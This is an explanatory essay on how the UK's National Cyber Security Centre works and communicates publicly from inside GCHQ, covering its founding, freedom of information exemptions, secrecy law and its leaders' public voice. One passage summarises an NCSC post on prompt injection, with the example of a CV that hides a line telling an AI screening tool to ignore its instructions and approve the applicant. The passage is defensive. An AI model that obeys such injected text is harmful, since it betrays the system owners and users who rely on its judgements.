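# How the UK's National Cyber Security Centre communicates in public from inside GCHQ, and what AI security institutes could learn from it

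## Why is a public cyber centre part of a secret agency?

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the British government's public authority on cyber security, the protection of computers, networks and data from attack. It opened in October 2016. Its staff publish guidance for households and companies, help victims of serious attacks and advise government departments on their own systems. It is also part of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the agency that gathers intelligence from communications, and has never hidden this. Its first chief executive, Ciaran Martin, welcomed readers to "GCHQ's new National Cyber Security Centre" in the blog post that launched it, *Making the UK the safest place to live and do business online*. The NCSC still describes itself as part of GCHQ.

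HM Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament Report* (2021) described a public-facing arm of a secret intelligence organisation as "a highly unusual undertaking". The government put the centre inside GCHQ because of what GCHQ does, and because few people elsewhere in government could do the defensive half of GCHQ's work.

### Two missions in one agency

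GCHQ began in 1919 as the Government Code and Cypher School, whose staff broke the German Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. The public first learned of the post-war agency in 1976, when two journalists described it in the magazine *Time Out*, according to SecurityWeek's *UK’s Top Spy Agency Coming Out of the Shadows*. Its ring-shaped main building, known as the Doughnut, stands behind barbed wire in Cheltenham, in the west of England.

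The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gave GCHQ two functions. The first is to monitor or interfere with electromagnetic and other emissions and the equipment that produces them, and to get information from them and from encrypted material. This lets GCHQ eavesdrop and hack, but only for national security, for the UK's economic well-being as far as people abroad affect it, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. The second is to give advice and assistance on cryptography and on protecting information, which the Act does not limit to those purposes.

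The Act did limit who could receive the advice. In 1994 the permitted recipients were the armed forces, government departments, and any other organisation chosen by a procedure that the Prime Minister could set. Parliament added "the general public" through the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The change took effect on 13 February 2017, four months after the NCSC began publishing advice and one day before the Queen opened its headquarters.

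Gathering intelligence and protecting systems draw on the same skills, since people who know how codes fail are well placed to build better ones. GCHQ's leaders like to point out that Alan Turing, famous for his work on Enigma, spent more of his career with the agency on securing speech than on breaking ciphers. But the two functions can conflict. Suppose GCHQ's staff find a flaw in the software of a popular phone. Those who gather intelligence could use it to read a target's messages, while those who protect systems would want the manufacturer to fix it, which would stop anyone, including GCHQ, from using it. If nobody tells the manufacturer, every owner of that phone stays exposed to any criminal or foreign agency that finds the same flaw.

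The design of security products raises the same difficulty. A few months before the NCSC opened, a dispute broke out over MIKEY-SAKKE, a method that GCHQ's information security arm, CESG, had designed for agreeing the keys that encrypt a phone call. GCHQ would certify only voice products that used it. In *Insecure by design*, the security researcher Steven Murdoch (2016) objected that the network provider generates every user's private key from a single master key, so whoever holds the master key can decrypt all calls, past and present, without anyone noticing. In most encrypted messaging, the devices at each end create their own keys and the provider never holds them. Murdoch pointed to a related design that would have forced an eavesdropper to interfere actively in each call, which is much harder. He argued that GCHQ's staff were too capable to have chosen the weaker design by mistake,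 so they must have wanted the surveillance it allowed.

GCHQ rejected this. International Business Times' *GCHQ-developed phone software vulnerable to surveillance by government* quoted a spokesperson saying the agency did "not recognise the claims". It also reported Murdoch's view that GCHQ has a conflict of interest because it exists both to prevent spying and to spy. The technical part of his complaint is sound, because the provider's power to decrypt follows from a published standard. The motive is an inference, since an organisation that runs its own phone system might want such a master key for reasons unrelated to GCHQ. But even if Murdoch was wrong about this case, a buyer who read CESG's recommendation could not tell which of the two missions had shaped it.

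### CESG before 2016

The Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG) grew out of the cryptography that protected military and intelligence secrets. As government departments came to hold more records about citizens, CESG began to advise them too, and officials came to call it the National Technical Authority for Information Assurance. Robert Hannigan, later GCHQ's director, ran the response when the government lost 25 million child benefit records in 2007. In *IA15*, a speech to the government's information security conference, Hannigan (2015) called the expertise that GCHQ lent him "absolutely vital".

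Hannigan (2019) gives a fuller and much less flattering account of CESG in *Organising a Government for Cyber*, a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI. He describes a kind of consultancy with limited powers and a mixed reputation among the departments it served. Apart from a core of dedicated experts, many GCHQ staff thought of a posting there as a step backwards or down, and intelligence gathering was the more glamorous work. Hannigan credits his two predecessors with doing much to restore the balance, but judges that at the end of the 2000s CESG was not ready to lead in public on behalf of the whole country.

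The centre sits within GCHQ partly because of secrecy. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ wrote a paper on how two people might communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. This idea, public-key cryptography, now protects almost everything people do online. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, long after academics elsewhere had discovered it independently. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hannigan (2016) released copies of Ellis's original papers and conceded that the agency had been "not instinctively keen to share" with outside academics.

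GCHQ had started to work more openly before anyone announced a new centre, though this was still a minor activity in a secret organisation. In 2012 Iain Lobban, then its director, launched *10 Steps to Cyber Security*, a guide for company boards that GCHQ produced with two government departments and the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), an arm of the security service MI5. It advised directors to treat cyber attack as one more business risk to manage, at a time when most of them left the subject to the IT department, and it gave staff behaviour as much weight as technical fixes. Lobban and the head of MI5 presented it in person to the chief executives of Britain's largest listed companies. In November 2015 GCHQ went further and put about 400 pages of its guidance on a public website.

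### The case for GCHQ, and the doubts

By 2015 companies did not know whom in government to ask about cyber security. Hannigan recalls that some years earlier about 15 departments, agencies and police bodies each believed they had a key role in it, and few of their people had deep technical skills. Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England, complained to Hannigan and to the Chancellor, George Osborne, who chaired the ministerial committee on cyber security. Surveys also showed that urging companies to do better had brought real improvement but had then stopped working.

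In *Chancellor's speech to GCHQ on cyber security*, Osborne (2015) promised to replace the "alphabet soup" of agencies with one centre. The centre would report to GCHQ's director so it could draw on expertise that had to stay secret, and it would have "a strong public face".

Many departments would have preferred a looser arrangement. Officials considered housing the existing bodies together with a coordinator, as Australia did at the time, and leaving each department in charge of its own staff. Hannigan says this fell well short of what ministers wanted, and he gives three main reasons for choosing GCHQ.

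The most obvious reason for putting the centre inside GCHQ was expertise. Only GCHQ's CESG and a small group in CPNI recruited and kept specialists. David Cameron, then Prime Minister, told Hannigan that many departments sat round the table during an incident, but most of the questions ended up with GCHQ.

Secret data was another reason to put the centre inside GCHQ. For some years officials had assumed that non-secret bodies could deal with most incidents and call on GCHQ for the most sophisticated ones. In practice, Hannigan writes, it was GCHQ that detected a rising number of high-grade attacks and defended against them. In his first speech as head of the centre, *Billington Cyber Security Summit*, Martin (2016) even said that its advice would "only count" because the hard data and expertise of an agency with both missions stood behind it.

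The last reason was that allied intelligence agencies already exchanged material with GCHQ and trusted it to keep that material safe. They would not have dealt easily with a new civil service body, however competent.

These reasons are not equally strong. MI5 handed its own cyber specialists to the NCSC, and a government could in principle have moved CESG's specialists out of GCHQ in the same way. Access to intelligence and the confidence of allies are much harder to move than expertise, and the argument for GCHQ rests mostly on them. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, made the case for separation in *NHS ransom shows GCHQ putting us at risk* (2017), a statement published days after the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals across the National Health Service. It argued that GCHQ had "a tremendous conflict of interest", because it must weigh its secret hacking tools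 against the danger they pose to bodies like the health service, and that the defensive role should leave GCHQ altogether. Hannigan's chapter on the founding responds to the idea of an outside body only on practical grounds and does not discuss the conflict of interest.

It does record other doubts. Departments feared losing control to a part of the secret world with an unusual culture. Hannigan says they came round because MI5's director general, Andrew Parker, decided to give up his own staff first. Some politicians worried about Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence analyst whose leaks had exposed mass interception of internet traffic by GCHQ and its American counterpart. There was also the question of whether companies would work with a centre that belonged to GCHQ. Hannigan says that industry was "universally in favour" and that public opinion had always supported the agency.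 He cites nothing for either claim, and the first seems to conflict with what he told an audience two years earlier. SC Magazine's *CyberUK 2017* (2017) reported him saying that Snowden's greatest impact was arguably to "poison the relationships" between government and Silicon Valley, although things had since improved. Perhaps British banks and utilities wanted a single expert adviser while American technology firms kept their distance, which would explain both statements but would also mean that industry support was not universal.

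The greater resistance was probably inside GCHQ. Working in public affected the later careers of people in a secret service, and even CESG was unsure it wanted national responsibility. As the NCSC recruited some of the agency's best people, those who remained grew uneasy. In a *Telegraph* article reported by SecurityWeek, Jeremy Fleming, who succeeded Hannigan in 2017, wrote that the centre's way of working could "feel deeply challenging" for an organisation used to secrecy.

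Nearly all of this account comes from Hannigan, who ran GCHQ when it gained the new centre and is defending his own decision. William Hague, who wrote the paper's admiring foreword, had chaired the Cabinet committee on cyber security. In the preface, RUSI describes the paper as a personal perspective rather than traditional research, and outsiders cannot check what Cameron or Carney said in private. The account is somewhat more credible where it goes against Hannigan's interest, as it does on CESG's low standing. He also admits that in 2019 the NCSC depended too heavily on a few world-class experts and had yet to face bad publicity for a failure.

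Placing the centre inside GCHQ also had a drawback. After leaving the NCSC, Martin told a conference that his biggest regret was underestimating organised crime. According to ITPro's *NCSC founder details 'biggest regret' in underestimating organised cyber crime*, he said that having GCHQ as its parent gave the centre an incentive to concentrate on hostile states. The secret data that justified placing the centre there also drew its attention to the threats that intelligence agencies already watch.

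### Why it had to work in the open

GCHQ could protect government networks with little public communication, but most of attackers' targets are outside government. Osborne told companies to assume that every British network would be attacked, and he disclosed that GCHQ was monitoring threats from advanced adversaries against 450 firms. No secret service could monitor threats to the whole economy in that way.

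Most victims didn't need it either. In his early speeches, Martin repeatedly described how crude the typical attack was. The 2015 attack on the telecoms company TalkTalk, which made headlines, used a technique from the late 1990s in which the attacker types commands into an ordinary form on a website. In *Defending the borders of your business in a digital era*, Martin (2017) described a business with four employees facing a £1,500 ransom demand and having to tell its customers that criminals had their data. Plain advice, given early enough by a source its owner had heard of, would have helped that business. Martin said that cyber security, "a team sport", could not come solely from a top-secret site far from the headquarters of government and industry.

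The NCSC also had no power to compel organisations to follow its advice, so it relied mainly on persuasion and needed them to believe what it said. Its founders resisted proposals to make it a regulator because companies tell regulators less, and the centre needed companies to report what attackers were doing on their networks. System owners remained responsible for their own risks.

Technical specialists were the hardest audience to convince. They routinely publish their code and thinking for others to criticise, and Hannigan concluded that the NCSC could win their respect only by being "open and accountable in a way not normally possible in the intelligence community". The NCSC therefore explained the reasoning behind its advice and invited replies, partly through mostly anonymous expert blogs. In 2016 Martin also promised to publish data on what was and was not working. He said, "If we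 fail, we don't expect to be able to hide", but admitted that such exposure was "not always comfortable" for people from the secret world.

The centre's founders wanted openness because the defensive mission would fail without it, and they designed it to share knowledge with people outside the agency. HM Government's *Prospectus Introducing the National Cyber Security Centre* (2016) has a passage headed "Open and Accountable", which proposes to make the benefits of the intelligence agencies' capabilities available to as many people as possible. The passage also commits the centre to following the law, keeping to "a strong ethical framework" and being accountable for its work. Elsewhere the prospectus promises free technical guidance online, but it does not offer the public a view into GCHQ.

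### The building and the chain of command

The new centre absorbed CESG, CPNI's cyber specialists, the national computer emergency response team and a small unit that assessed cyber threats. Police and prosecutors stayed outside because British law enforcement is independent of ministers and agencies, but the National Crime Agency worked closely with the centre.

The government leased space for the headquarters in Nova South, a new commercial building in Victoria, central London, near the Whitehall ministries. Martin described a small classified area with a link to Cheltenham, surrounded by a mostly open venue with a media suite and a conference centre. Most of the work there was to be unclassified so that people without security clearance, including staff on loan from private companies, could come in. In 2019 the building hosted 200 events for nearly 9,000 people, including events run by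 other departments that lacked the space.

The founders meant the NCSC's London office, in Victoria, to be seen by visitors, but it never housed the whole organisation. Hannigan put the NCSC's staff in 2019 at around 740, and he expected that several hundred of them would probably always need to work in GCHQ's high-security buildings in Cheltenham and elsewhere.

The Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of parliamentarians that oversees the agencies, reported in November 2020 that the choice of Nova South as the centre's London headquarters had "prioritised image over cost". A site in Canary Wharf, in east London, had scored best on the original criteria and fitted the budget, but GCHQ opposed it. According to BBC News' *GCHQ put 'image before cost' with new building*, George Osborne, then chancellor, overruled the National Security Adviser's strong advice against Nova South, and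 GCHQ had to find almost £3 million a year from its own budget to cover the shortfall. The government replied that the adviser had later approved the business case, that no operations had suffered, and that the centre had to be close to ministers to handle a major incident.

The committee had already noticed a weakness in that defence, since impressing visitors from industry should have mattered less if the aim was to be near Whitehall. Hannigan had said in 2017 that the headquarters was in Victoria because it "had to feel like it was joined with industry". The location was probably meant to serve both purposes. The committee accepted that a public-facing body in London might reasonably cost more than the average government office, and said that its criticism did not reflect on the quality of the NCSC's work.

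The NCSC's chief executive sits on GCHQ's board and reports to GCHQ's director, who reports to the Foreign Secretary, while a Cabinet Office minister answers to Parliament for cyber security strategy. Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, told his MIT audience in 2016 that he was accountable to the Prime Minister for the state of the country's cyber security "just as much, if not more" than for intelligence. If the NCSC's duty to warn the public ever conflicted with an intelligence operation, the chief executive would therefore have to make the case for a warning to the director, who is responsible for both.

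## What do the law and classification keep from the public?

The NCSC publishes a great deal, but it chooses what to publish and when. Freedom of information law gives people a right to demand records on subjects they choose, but it doesn't cover GCHQ. A citizen therefore couldn't use the law to find out whether GCHQ's director had ever turned down the NCSC's case for a public warning.

Anyone can write to a British public authority, such as a ministry, council or hospital trust, and ask for information. The authority normally has 20 working days to say whether it holds the information and to hand it over, unless an exemption applies. If it refuses, the person who asked can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal.

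### Section 23

The *Freedom of Information Act 2000* leaves the intelligence agencies off its list of public authorities, so a request sent to GCHQ or the NCSC has no legal force. Section 23 also exempts information held by other public bodies if it came directly or indirectly from one of the security bodies listed in that section, or relates to one. Those bodies include GCHQ, MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service and the special forces. The NCSC is not listed, but it has no separate existence in law. The NCSC and ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) describes its powers and functions as "those of GCHQ".

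The Upper Tribunal's *AL v ICO, The FCO and The National Archives* (2020), a ruling against the historian Andrew Lownie, describes the law using an image from an earlier case. Parliament shut the front door by leaving the agencies off the list of public authorities covered by the Freedom of Information Act, and section 23 of the Act shuts the back door by preventing people from getting the same information from a ministry.

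An official who applies section 23 has to decide only whether the information came from a listed body or relates to one, not whether releasing it would do harm. Most exemptions also require the official to weigh the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in disclosure, but section 23 normally does not. According to the ICO's guidance for public authorities, *Section 23*, "relates to" covers anything linked to a listed body's activities. The exemption has even covered correspondence between Matt Hancock, a former health secretary, and the peer Michelle Mone, according to the ICO's *Department of Health and Social Care* (2023).

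The 2020 ruling also approves an earlier tribunal's statement that even harmless disclosure happens only "on the initiative or with the consent of the body concerned", which fairly describes everything the NCSC publishes.

In a later Lownie case, the First-tier Tribunal (2023) remarked that section 23 protects even the most trivial information, such as GCHQ's public Twitter feed, an example it took from earlier rulings. Anyone can read the feed online, but when GCHQ publishes something, nobody gains a legal right to obtain the same material from another body that holds it.

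A copy of the NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) on the technology news site The Stack also has a notice on each page that the contents are exempt under the Act, with an NCSC address for queries. The label is legally correct, since any department that held the file could refuse to release it, but it looks absurd on an upbeat account of the year for general readers. The official executive summary on the NCSC's own website (NCSC, 2022) has no such notice, and its last page allows anyone to re-use NCSC information under the Open Government Licence. The copy on The Stack lacks the finished design, so it was probably an advance text for journalists with a standard footer still attached.

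Section 23 does not cover information whose connection to a listed body is too remote, and the ICO expects officials to separate out any such material. In a case about a drone strike in Syria that killed two British citizens, a tribunal found that legal analysis of the strike fell outside section 23, although the government could still withhold it on other grounds. The exemption also stops being absolute once records are more than 20 years old and in the National Archives, so officials must then weigh the public interest. An NCSC letter from 2016 could not reach that stage before the end of 2036.

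### Section 24 and the refusal to confirm or deny

Section 24 covers information outside section 23 that an authority must keep secret to safeguard national security. The authority must show that secrecy is needed and then weigh the public interest. The ICO illustrates the difference with a request to the Home Office for GCHQ's address. Confirming that it holds the address would disclose something relating to a listed body, so section 23 technically applies. But the address is on a government website, so confirming this poses no threat and section 24 does not apply.

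Requesters sometimes win under section 24. The Foreign Office refused to say whether it held information on the number, nature and effects of cyber attacks against it, but ICO's *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2018) upheld that refusal for only one part of the request. The ICO (2026) overruled the Cabinet Office's refusal to say whether officials had flagged requests about the Gatwick Airport drone incident to a central clearing house. The Commissioner found no national security need for the refusal and added that the public interest, which would not have counted under section 23, favoured an answer in any case.

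Both sections allow an authority to neither confirm nor deny that it holds information. The ICO's guidance explains why with an imaginary request to the Home Office about a security body's investigation into Mr X. If the Home Office truthfully replied that it had nothing, the requester would learn that the security body was not currently interested in Mr X. Authorities also have to use this response consistently. If officials said for three years that they held no file and refused to comment in the fourth, the change would reveal that an investigation had begun. But a parish council could not use this response to a request about an assassination plot, because nobody would expect it to hold secret information about one.

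A request that names GCHQ is particularly easy to refuse. During the Covid-19 pandemic, newspapers reported that a GCHQ team was working inside the Cabinet Office. Someone asked what legal authority the team had to process health data, arguing that health was outside GCHQ's remit and that the agency may have exceeded its powers. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2022) still upheld the refusal to confirm or deny, because any answer would have revealed something about GCHQ.

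Authorities may even hide which section they are relying on. They can cite sections 23 and 24 as alternatives, because naming the one that applies would reveal whether a security body was involved. Lownie asked in 2019 for files on the Soviet spy Guy Burgess. The judge opened the Upper Tribunal's decision in *Lownie v Information Commissioner and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2024) by admitting that he could not explain what the case was about: "I can't even say why it's secret, because that's a secret too." Lownie lost his appeal without learning which section applied.

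### A letter to a hospital

Suppose ransomware shuts down a hospital's booking system. The NCSC sends the hospital trust written advice, and months later a former patient asks the trust for a copy.

If a patient asks a hospital trust for a letter it received from the NCSC, the trust has to reply because it is a public authority. Its information officer first checks where the letter came from. The letter is exempt because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which is listed in section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act. This applies even if the letter only contains advice to test backups, or if the same advice is on the NCSC's website. The patient cannot argue that hundreds of cancelled operations outweigh the need for secrecy, because there is no public interest test for a recent record.

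The officer then has to decide whether to confirm that the letter exists. Doing so would reveal that the NCSC had advised the trust, which is itself information relating to GCHQ, so the trust may refuse to confirm or deny that it holds the letter. If the trust has already announced that the NCSC was helping, refusing would achieve little, and the ICO encourages authorities to be open when they obviously hold the information.

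Next, the trust may consult the NCSC. The ICO has agreed with the NCSC to refer to it any request for material the NCSC supplied. That agreement does not bind hospitals, but a cautious trust would probably do the same. The NCSC does not have to answer the patient. It could consent to release, since section 23 removes the patient's right to the letter but does not forbid the trust to share it.

If the patient complains, the ICO checks whether the letter came from or relates to a listed body. Instead of reading the letter, the ICO may accept a written explanation from a senior official who has seen it. A minister can also certify that section 23 applies, and the certificate is conclusive evidence unless an appeal overturns it.

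The patient would do better to ask about the trust's own conduct, such as how many operations it cancelled, what the recovery cost and when it last tested its backups. The trust may still have other grounds for refusing. When asked whether it followed the NCSC's *10 Steps to Cyber Security*, the Birmingham hospital trust UHB withheld the answer under section 31, which protects the prevention and detection of crime, but disclosed that it fixed critical flaws within 14 days. The East Lancashire trust ELHT has cited section 24 to protect information about its defences. In *London Borough of Hackney* (2022), the ICO let the council withhold information about a 2020 cyber attack under section 31 alone. An authority using either section has to argue that disclosure would do some harm, and the requester can dispute that.

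### What staff may disclose

Section 23 covers a leaflet and an intercepted phone call alike, but government classification distinguishes between them. Officials mark information as Official, Secret or Top Secret according to the harm its release could do, and the marking determines who may read it and on which systems. For example, when the NCSC shares material marked Secret or above with the ICO, the two may restrict it to named people or to staff with security clearance. A marking alone is not a ground for refusing a freedom of information request, but section 23 covers the NCSC's documents whether or not they are marked.

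Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, current and former members of the intelligence services commit a crime if they disclose, without lawful authority, any information about security or intelligence that they obtained through their work. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the disclosure was damaging, although they do for most other officials. In 2002 the country's highest court ruled that David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper, could not defend himself by arguing that the disclosure served the public interest. The same law applies to GCHQ's staff. In 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator there, leaked an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegations. Prosecutors charged her but later dropped the case.

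An NCSC specialist who blogs about passwords therefore needs their employer's permission. A colleague who thought GCHQ was wrongly keeping quiet about a threat could complain internally or to an oversight body, but could not lawfully tell the public about it.

The NCSC usually publishes its conclusions and protective advice without the intelligence behind them. If it published a message that GCHQ had intercepted between two hackers, the hackers would learn which channel was unsafe and stop using it. A detail known to only a few people could expose a human source. Allies who saw their secrets in print might stop sharing them. The 2022 review says that "not all its work can be disclosed publicly". It also calls its list of technical projects a snapshot of "avowed" work, the intelligence term for activity that an agency officially acknowledges.

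The NCSC withholds most victims' names for a different reason. Victims would tell it less if they expected it to pass what they said to the ICO, which can fine them for failing to protect personal data. The review counts 18 ransomware incidents that needed a nationally coordinated response in a year. Its executive summary names one victim, South Staffordshire Water, describes another as a supplier to the NHS 111 telephone service, and leaves out the other 16.

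The NCSC has promised not to share a victim's information with the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), without the victim's consent. Its agreement with the ICO says that sharing without consent might also breach the GCHQ director's legal duty to limit disclosure. In ITPro's *NCSC will no longer flag security breaches to data regulator*, Joseph Carson, a scientist at the security company Thycotic, called the arrangement "hugely important". GCHQ's secrecy probably helps the NCSC's public work here, since companies can confide in the NCSC with less fear of the consequences.

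### The budget and the committee that sees it

Parliament funds MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ through one budget, the Single Intelligence Account. The government publishes the total but not how much of it goes to the NCSC. The centre has also received money from cross-government cyber security programmes, so even an exact figure for GCHQ would not show what the NCSC costs. According to the 2022 review, the centre sent organisations 34 million alerts about threats and weaknesses on their networks, but the public cannot work out what each alert cost or whether another body could have sent them more cheaply.

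Requests to other departments do not supply the missing information. In 2026 someone asked FCDO Services, an agency of the Foreign Office, which private companies held contracts to handle information for GCHQ and the Secret Intelligence Service, how much the contracts were worth, and how officials oversaw the contractors. In its reply, *FOI202600011S Contracts re. the Security Bodies* (2026), the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it held any of this information.

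The Intelligence and Security Committee can see much more. Its nine members, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, question the heads of the agencies in private and examine classified documents, including budgets. The Official Secrets Act binds them too. Ministers can withhold some sensitive material from the committee, and its powers over operations mostly cover those that have ended. The committee reports to Parliament under the Justice and Security Act 2013, as in its *Annual Report 2022–2023* (2023). The Prime Minister can remove passages from a report if publishing them would harm the agencies' work, and asterisks mark the gaps in the published version.

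The public therefore gets the committee's judgement with part of the evidence missing. That can still be valuable. People outside government know what the NCSC's London headquarters cost GCHQ only because the committee looked into it. But the committee decides what to investigate, and citizens cannot make it look into anything else. Section 23 also lists the committee and the judges who oversee surveillance as security bodies, so information about them is as hard to get as information about the agencies.

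### Does the rule need to be absolute?

Supporters of a blanket rule argue that outsiders cannot tell which information is harmless. The 2020 ruling quotes Lord Griffiths, a senior judge in the 1980s litigation over a former MI5 officer's memoirs. He warned that a trivial fact might be "the one missing piece in the jigsaw sought by some hostile intelligence agency". The Upper Tribunal judge agreed that an expert may learn something from material that looks dull to a tribunal. *Closed MI5 material in the Information Tribunal*, a post on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, describes an example under the separate rules on environmental information. MI5 refused to release its carbon emissions on national security grounds, and the ICO upheld the refusal. Energy use might hint at how much computing an agency does, so the refusal is less excessive than it first sounds.

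Selective refusals can also give secrets away. If hospital trusts released nine of the NCSC's letters and withheld the tenth, attackers would know which hospital to look at.

But Parliament passed the Act sixteen years before the NCSC opened, when the agencies published far less. The same rule now covers routine letters to hospitals and councils. Other exemptions already protect what victims say in confidence and the details of their defences, and also let trusts refuse to confirm or deny whether they hold information. A complete exclusion is not inevitable either. The National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart, is subject to freedom of information law, though other legislation lets it withhold most details of its activities. Section 23 has also protected material whose secrecy is hard to justify. When someone asked the Cabinet Office for its guidelines on answering requests about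 cyber attacks, ICO's *Cabinet Office* (2018) found that the guidelines were exempt.

The case for absolute secrecy is strong for intelligence but weak for ordinary security advice, much of which the NCSC would happily put on its website. Narrowing the exemption for such advice would leave open the more important question of whether GCHQ's intelligence interests have ever shaped what the NCSC tells the public. The records that could be used to answer it would mostly stay secret under any sensible law, so the public has to rely on the committee and on the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who independently oversees the agencies' surveillance powers.

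## Who speaks for the NCSC, and who stays unnamed?

The public has no legal right to see the NCSC's documents, but journalists, MPs and security researchers can question its leaders, who have appeared under their full names since 2016. Most of the specialists who write the centre's technical posts sign with a first name and an initial.

### The people at the top

Ciaran Martin, the first chief executive, was a career civil servant who had run cyber security at GCHQ. Hannigan recalls that Martin's background and style reassured people on all sides when the new centre was still contentious. Martin left in 2020. His successor, Lindy Cameron, also came from the civil service and stayed until 2024, when Felicity Oswald became interim chief executive. Richard Horne has held the job since October 2024, according to Silicon UK's *UK Underestimates Threat Of Cyber-Attacks, Says NCSC Head* (2024).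 He was previously a partner at the consulting firm PwC.

Ian Levy, technical director until 2022, was the NCSC's best-known technical voice in its early years. He devised Active Cyber Defence, a set of services that automatically block common attacks across the country. Ollie Whitehouse now fills a similar role as chief technology officer, and the NCSC's December 2026 blog post *Cryptographic agility* still names him in that post.

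Some officials below them have also appeared under their full names. In his paper, Hannigan credits Paul Chichester, then director of operations, and John Noble, the first director of incident response, who handled around 600 incidents in his first year.

### What a name adds

In June 2018 Martin answered questions from the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a group of MPs and peers, about the centre's funding and staff. But Hannigan notes that the exact breakdown of the funding remained opaque afterwards.

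A named leader also risks being wrong in public. In November 2026 Horne launched the centre's annual review with a warning that Britain faced the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) added in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. If the rise never comes, reporters can question Horne about it. He could reply that organisations listened and improved their defences, so the warning puts his reputation at less risk than it first appears. In the review, the NCSC also thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. That prediction has a date, but the public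 would probably still depend on the NCSC to say what software the attackers had used.

Horne's figures depend even more on his word. In April 2026 he told CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference, that the centre was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week. He said most of the gravest ones now came "directly or indirectly" from foreign states, Tabahriti (2026) reported for Reuters. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) records what he disclosed two months later in the Annual Security Lecture at RUSI. The centre had dealt with more than 200 incidents in the twelve months to May that hit critical infrastructure or the organisations supporting it. The centre believed about 75% of them were linked to states.

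Outsiders cannot reproduce these counts, because deciding who was behind an attack often depends on secret intelligence, but they can ask what the numbers mean. Four incidents a week is about 200 a year, almost the same as the infrastructure total, though the two figures count different things. A journalist could ask Horne how far they overlap.

A prepared speech gives journalists little chance to test an official. Reuters worked from a copy of the April speech, and Alexander Martin's article quoted the November one before Horne had delivered it, so the first reports consisted largely of the NCSC's own lines. Journalists can test an official harder in an interview. In May 2026, Wilson and Gray (2026) interviewed Whitehouse for nearly half an hour in *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, an episode of the independent security podcast Risky Business. They discussed why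 telling organisations to install software fixes faster is not enough now that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws. Whitehouse said organisations should also expose fewer systems to the internet and design their networks better.

### Has the voice become more formal?

When Levy left in October 2022, he published a farewell post on the NCSC's blog called *So long and thanks for all the bits*, a play on the title of a Douglas Adams novel. He told jokes, admitted failures, criticised industry schemes and questioned what the government expected of companies. Officials rarely write like this on a government website. Readers have more reason to believe an official's account of a success if he has also told them about failures, and security specialists are used to blunt argument. But because Levy was leaving, he had less to lose than colleagues who still had to deal with the same companies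 and ministers, so his post is a poor guide to how freely they could write.

A post from December 2025 is probably more typical. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explained a weakness in programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. If a recruiter uses such a program to check whether applicants meet a job's requirements, an applicant can hide a line in their CV telling the program to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview, and it may do so. Many security professionals assume this resembles SQL injection, the technique behind the TalkTalk attack.

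David C argued that the comparison is dangerous because the older problem has a proper fix. Programmers can make a database treat anything a visitor types as data and never as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. He concluded that there may never be a complete fix for language models. He advised developers to assume that an attacker can sometimes manipulate the model, and to use ordinary software to limit what it can do. For example, a program should not have access to powerful tools while it reads emails from strangers. He added that a language model may be the wrong choice if a system's owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

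The post is sober but personal. David C writes "I'd argue" when he gives an opinion. He warns readers about products that sellers claim will "stop" the attack, credits one of his design ideas to a discussion on X, and thanks an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger. He makes few jokes, although he ended an earlier post on language models with the footnote "Other ChatBots are available" (David C, 2023).

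Whitehouse's job is the closest to Levy's old one, so his writing makes the fairest comparison. In May 2026 he published NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, which gives clear advice but has little of Levy's playfulness. It opens like a briefing and defines "technical debt" as the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. The summary above his text says organisations "must act now". According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, he expected AI tools to expose many hidden flaws and set off a surge of urgent software updates.

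Like Levy, Whitehouse is willing to criticise. In a 2025 post, he and a colleague wrote that companies know how to build secure products but have too little commercial reason to, and that customers, insurers and the government bear the cost. They called for a national policy agenda to change this. The NCSC does not make policy, and the government had repeatedly delayed new cyber security laws, so the post put some pressure on ministers as well as on industry. The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall* described the centre as apparently "increasingly exasperated". Joe Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, told The Record that the NCSC seemed frustrated with companies that could do much better, and that the measures it listed were "lots of carrots".

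Horne's speeches are more theatrical. *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (Horne, 2026) begins with a woman running for a Tube train. She will get home early, discover her partner's affair and change her life only if she catches it. Horne also likes to describe cyber security as a contest. *NCSC CEO’s speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review* (Horne, 2024) has a passage under that heading, and in his RUSI lecture he said that "there are no spectators, we are all on the pitch".

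He can also be blunt. In November 2026 he said that "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades, and that executives who failed to act would have to explain themselves to investors and customers when food was missing from the shelves. But "we" covers everyone who has ever bought or sold a computer system, so he admitted much less than he would have by describing a mistake the NCSC itself had made.

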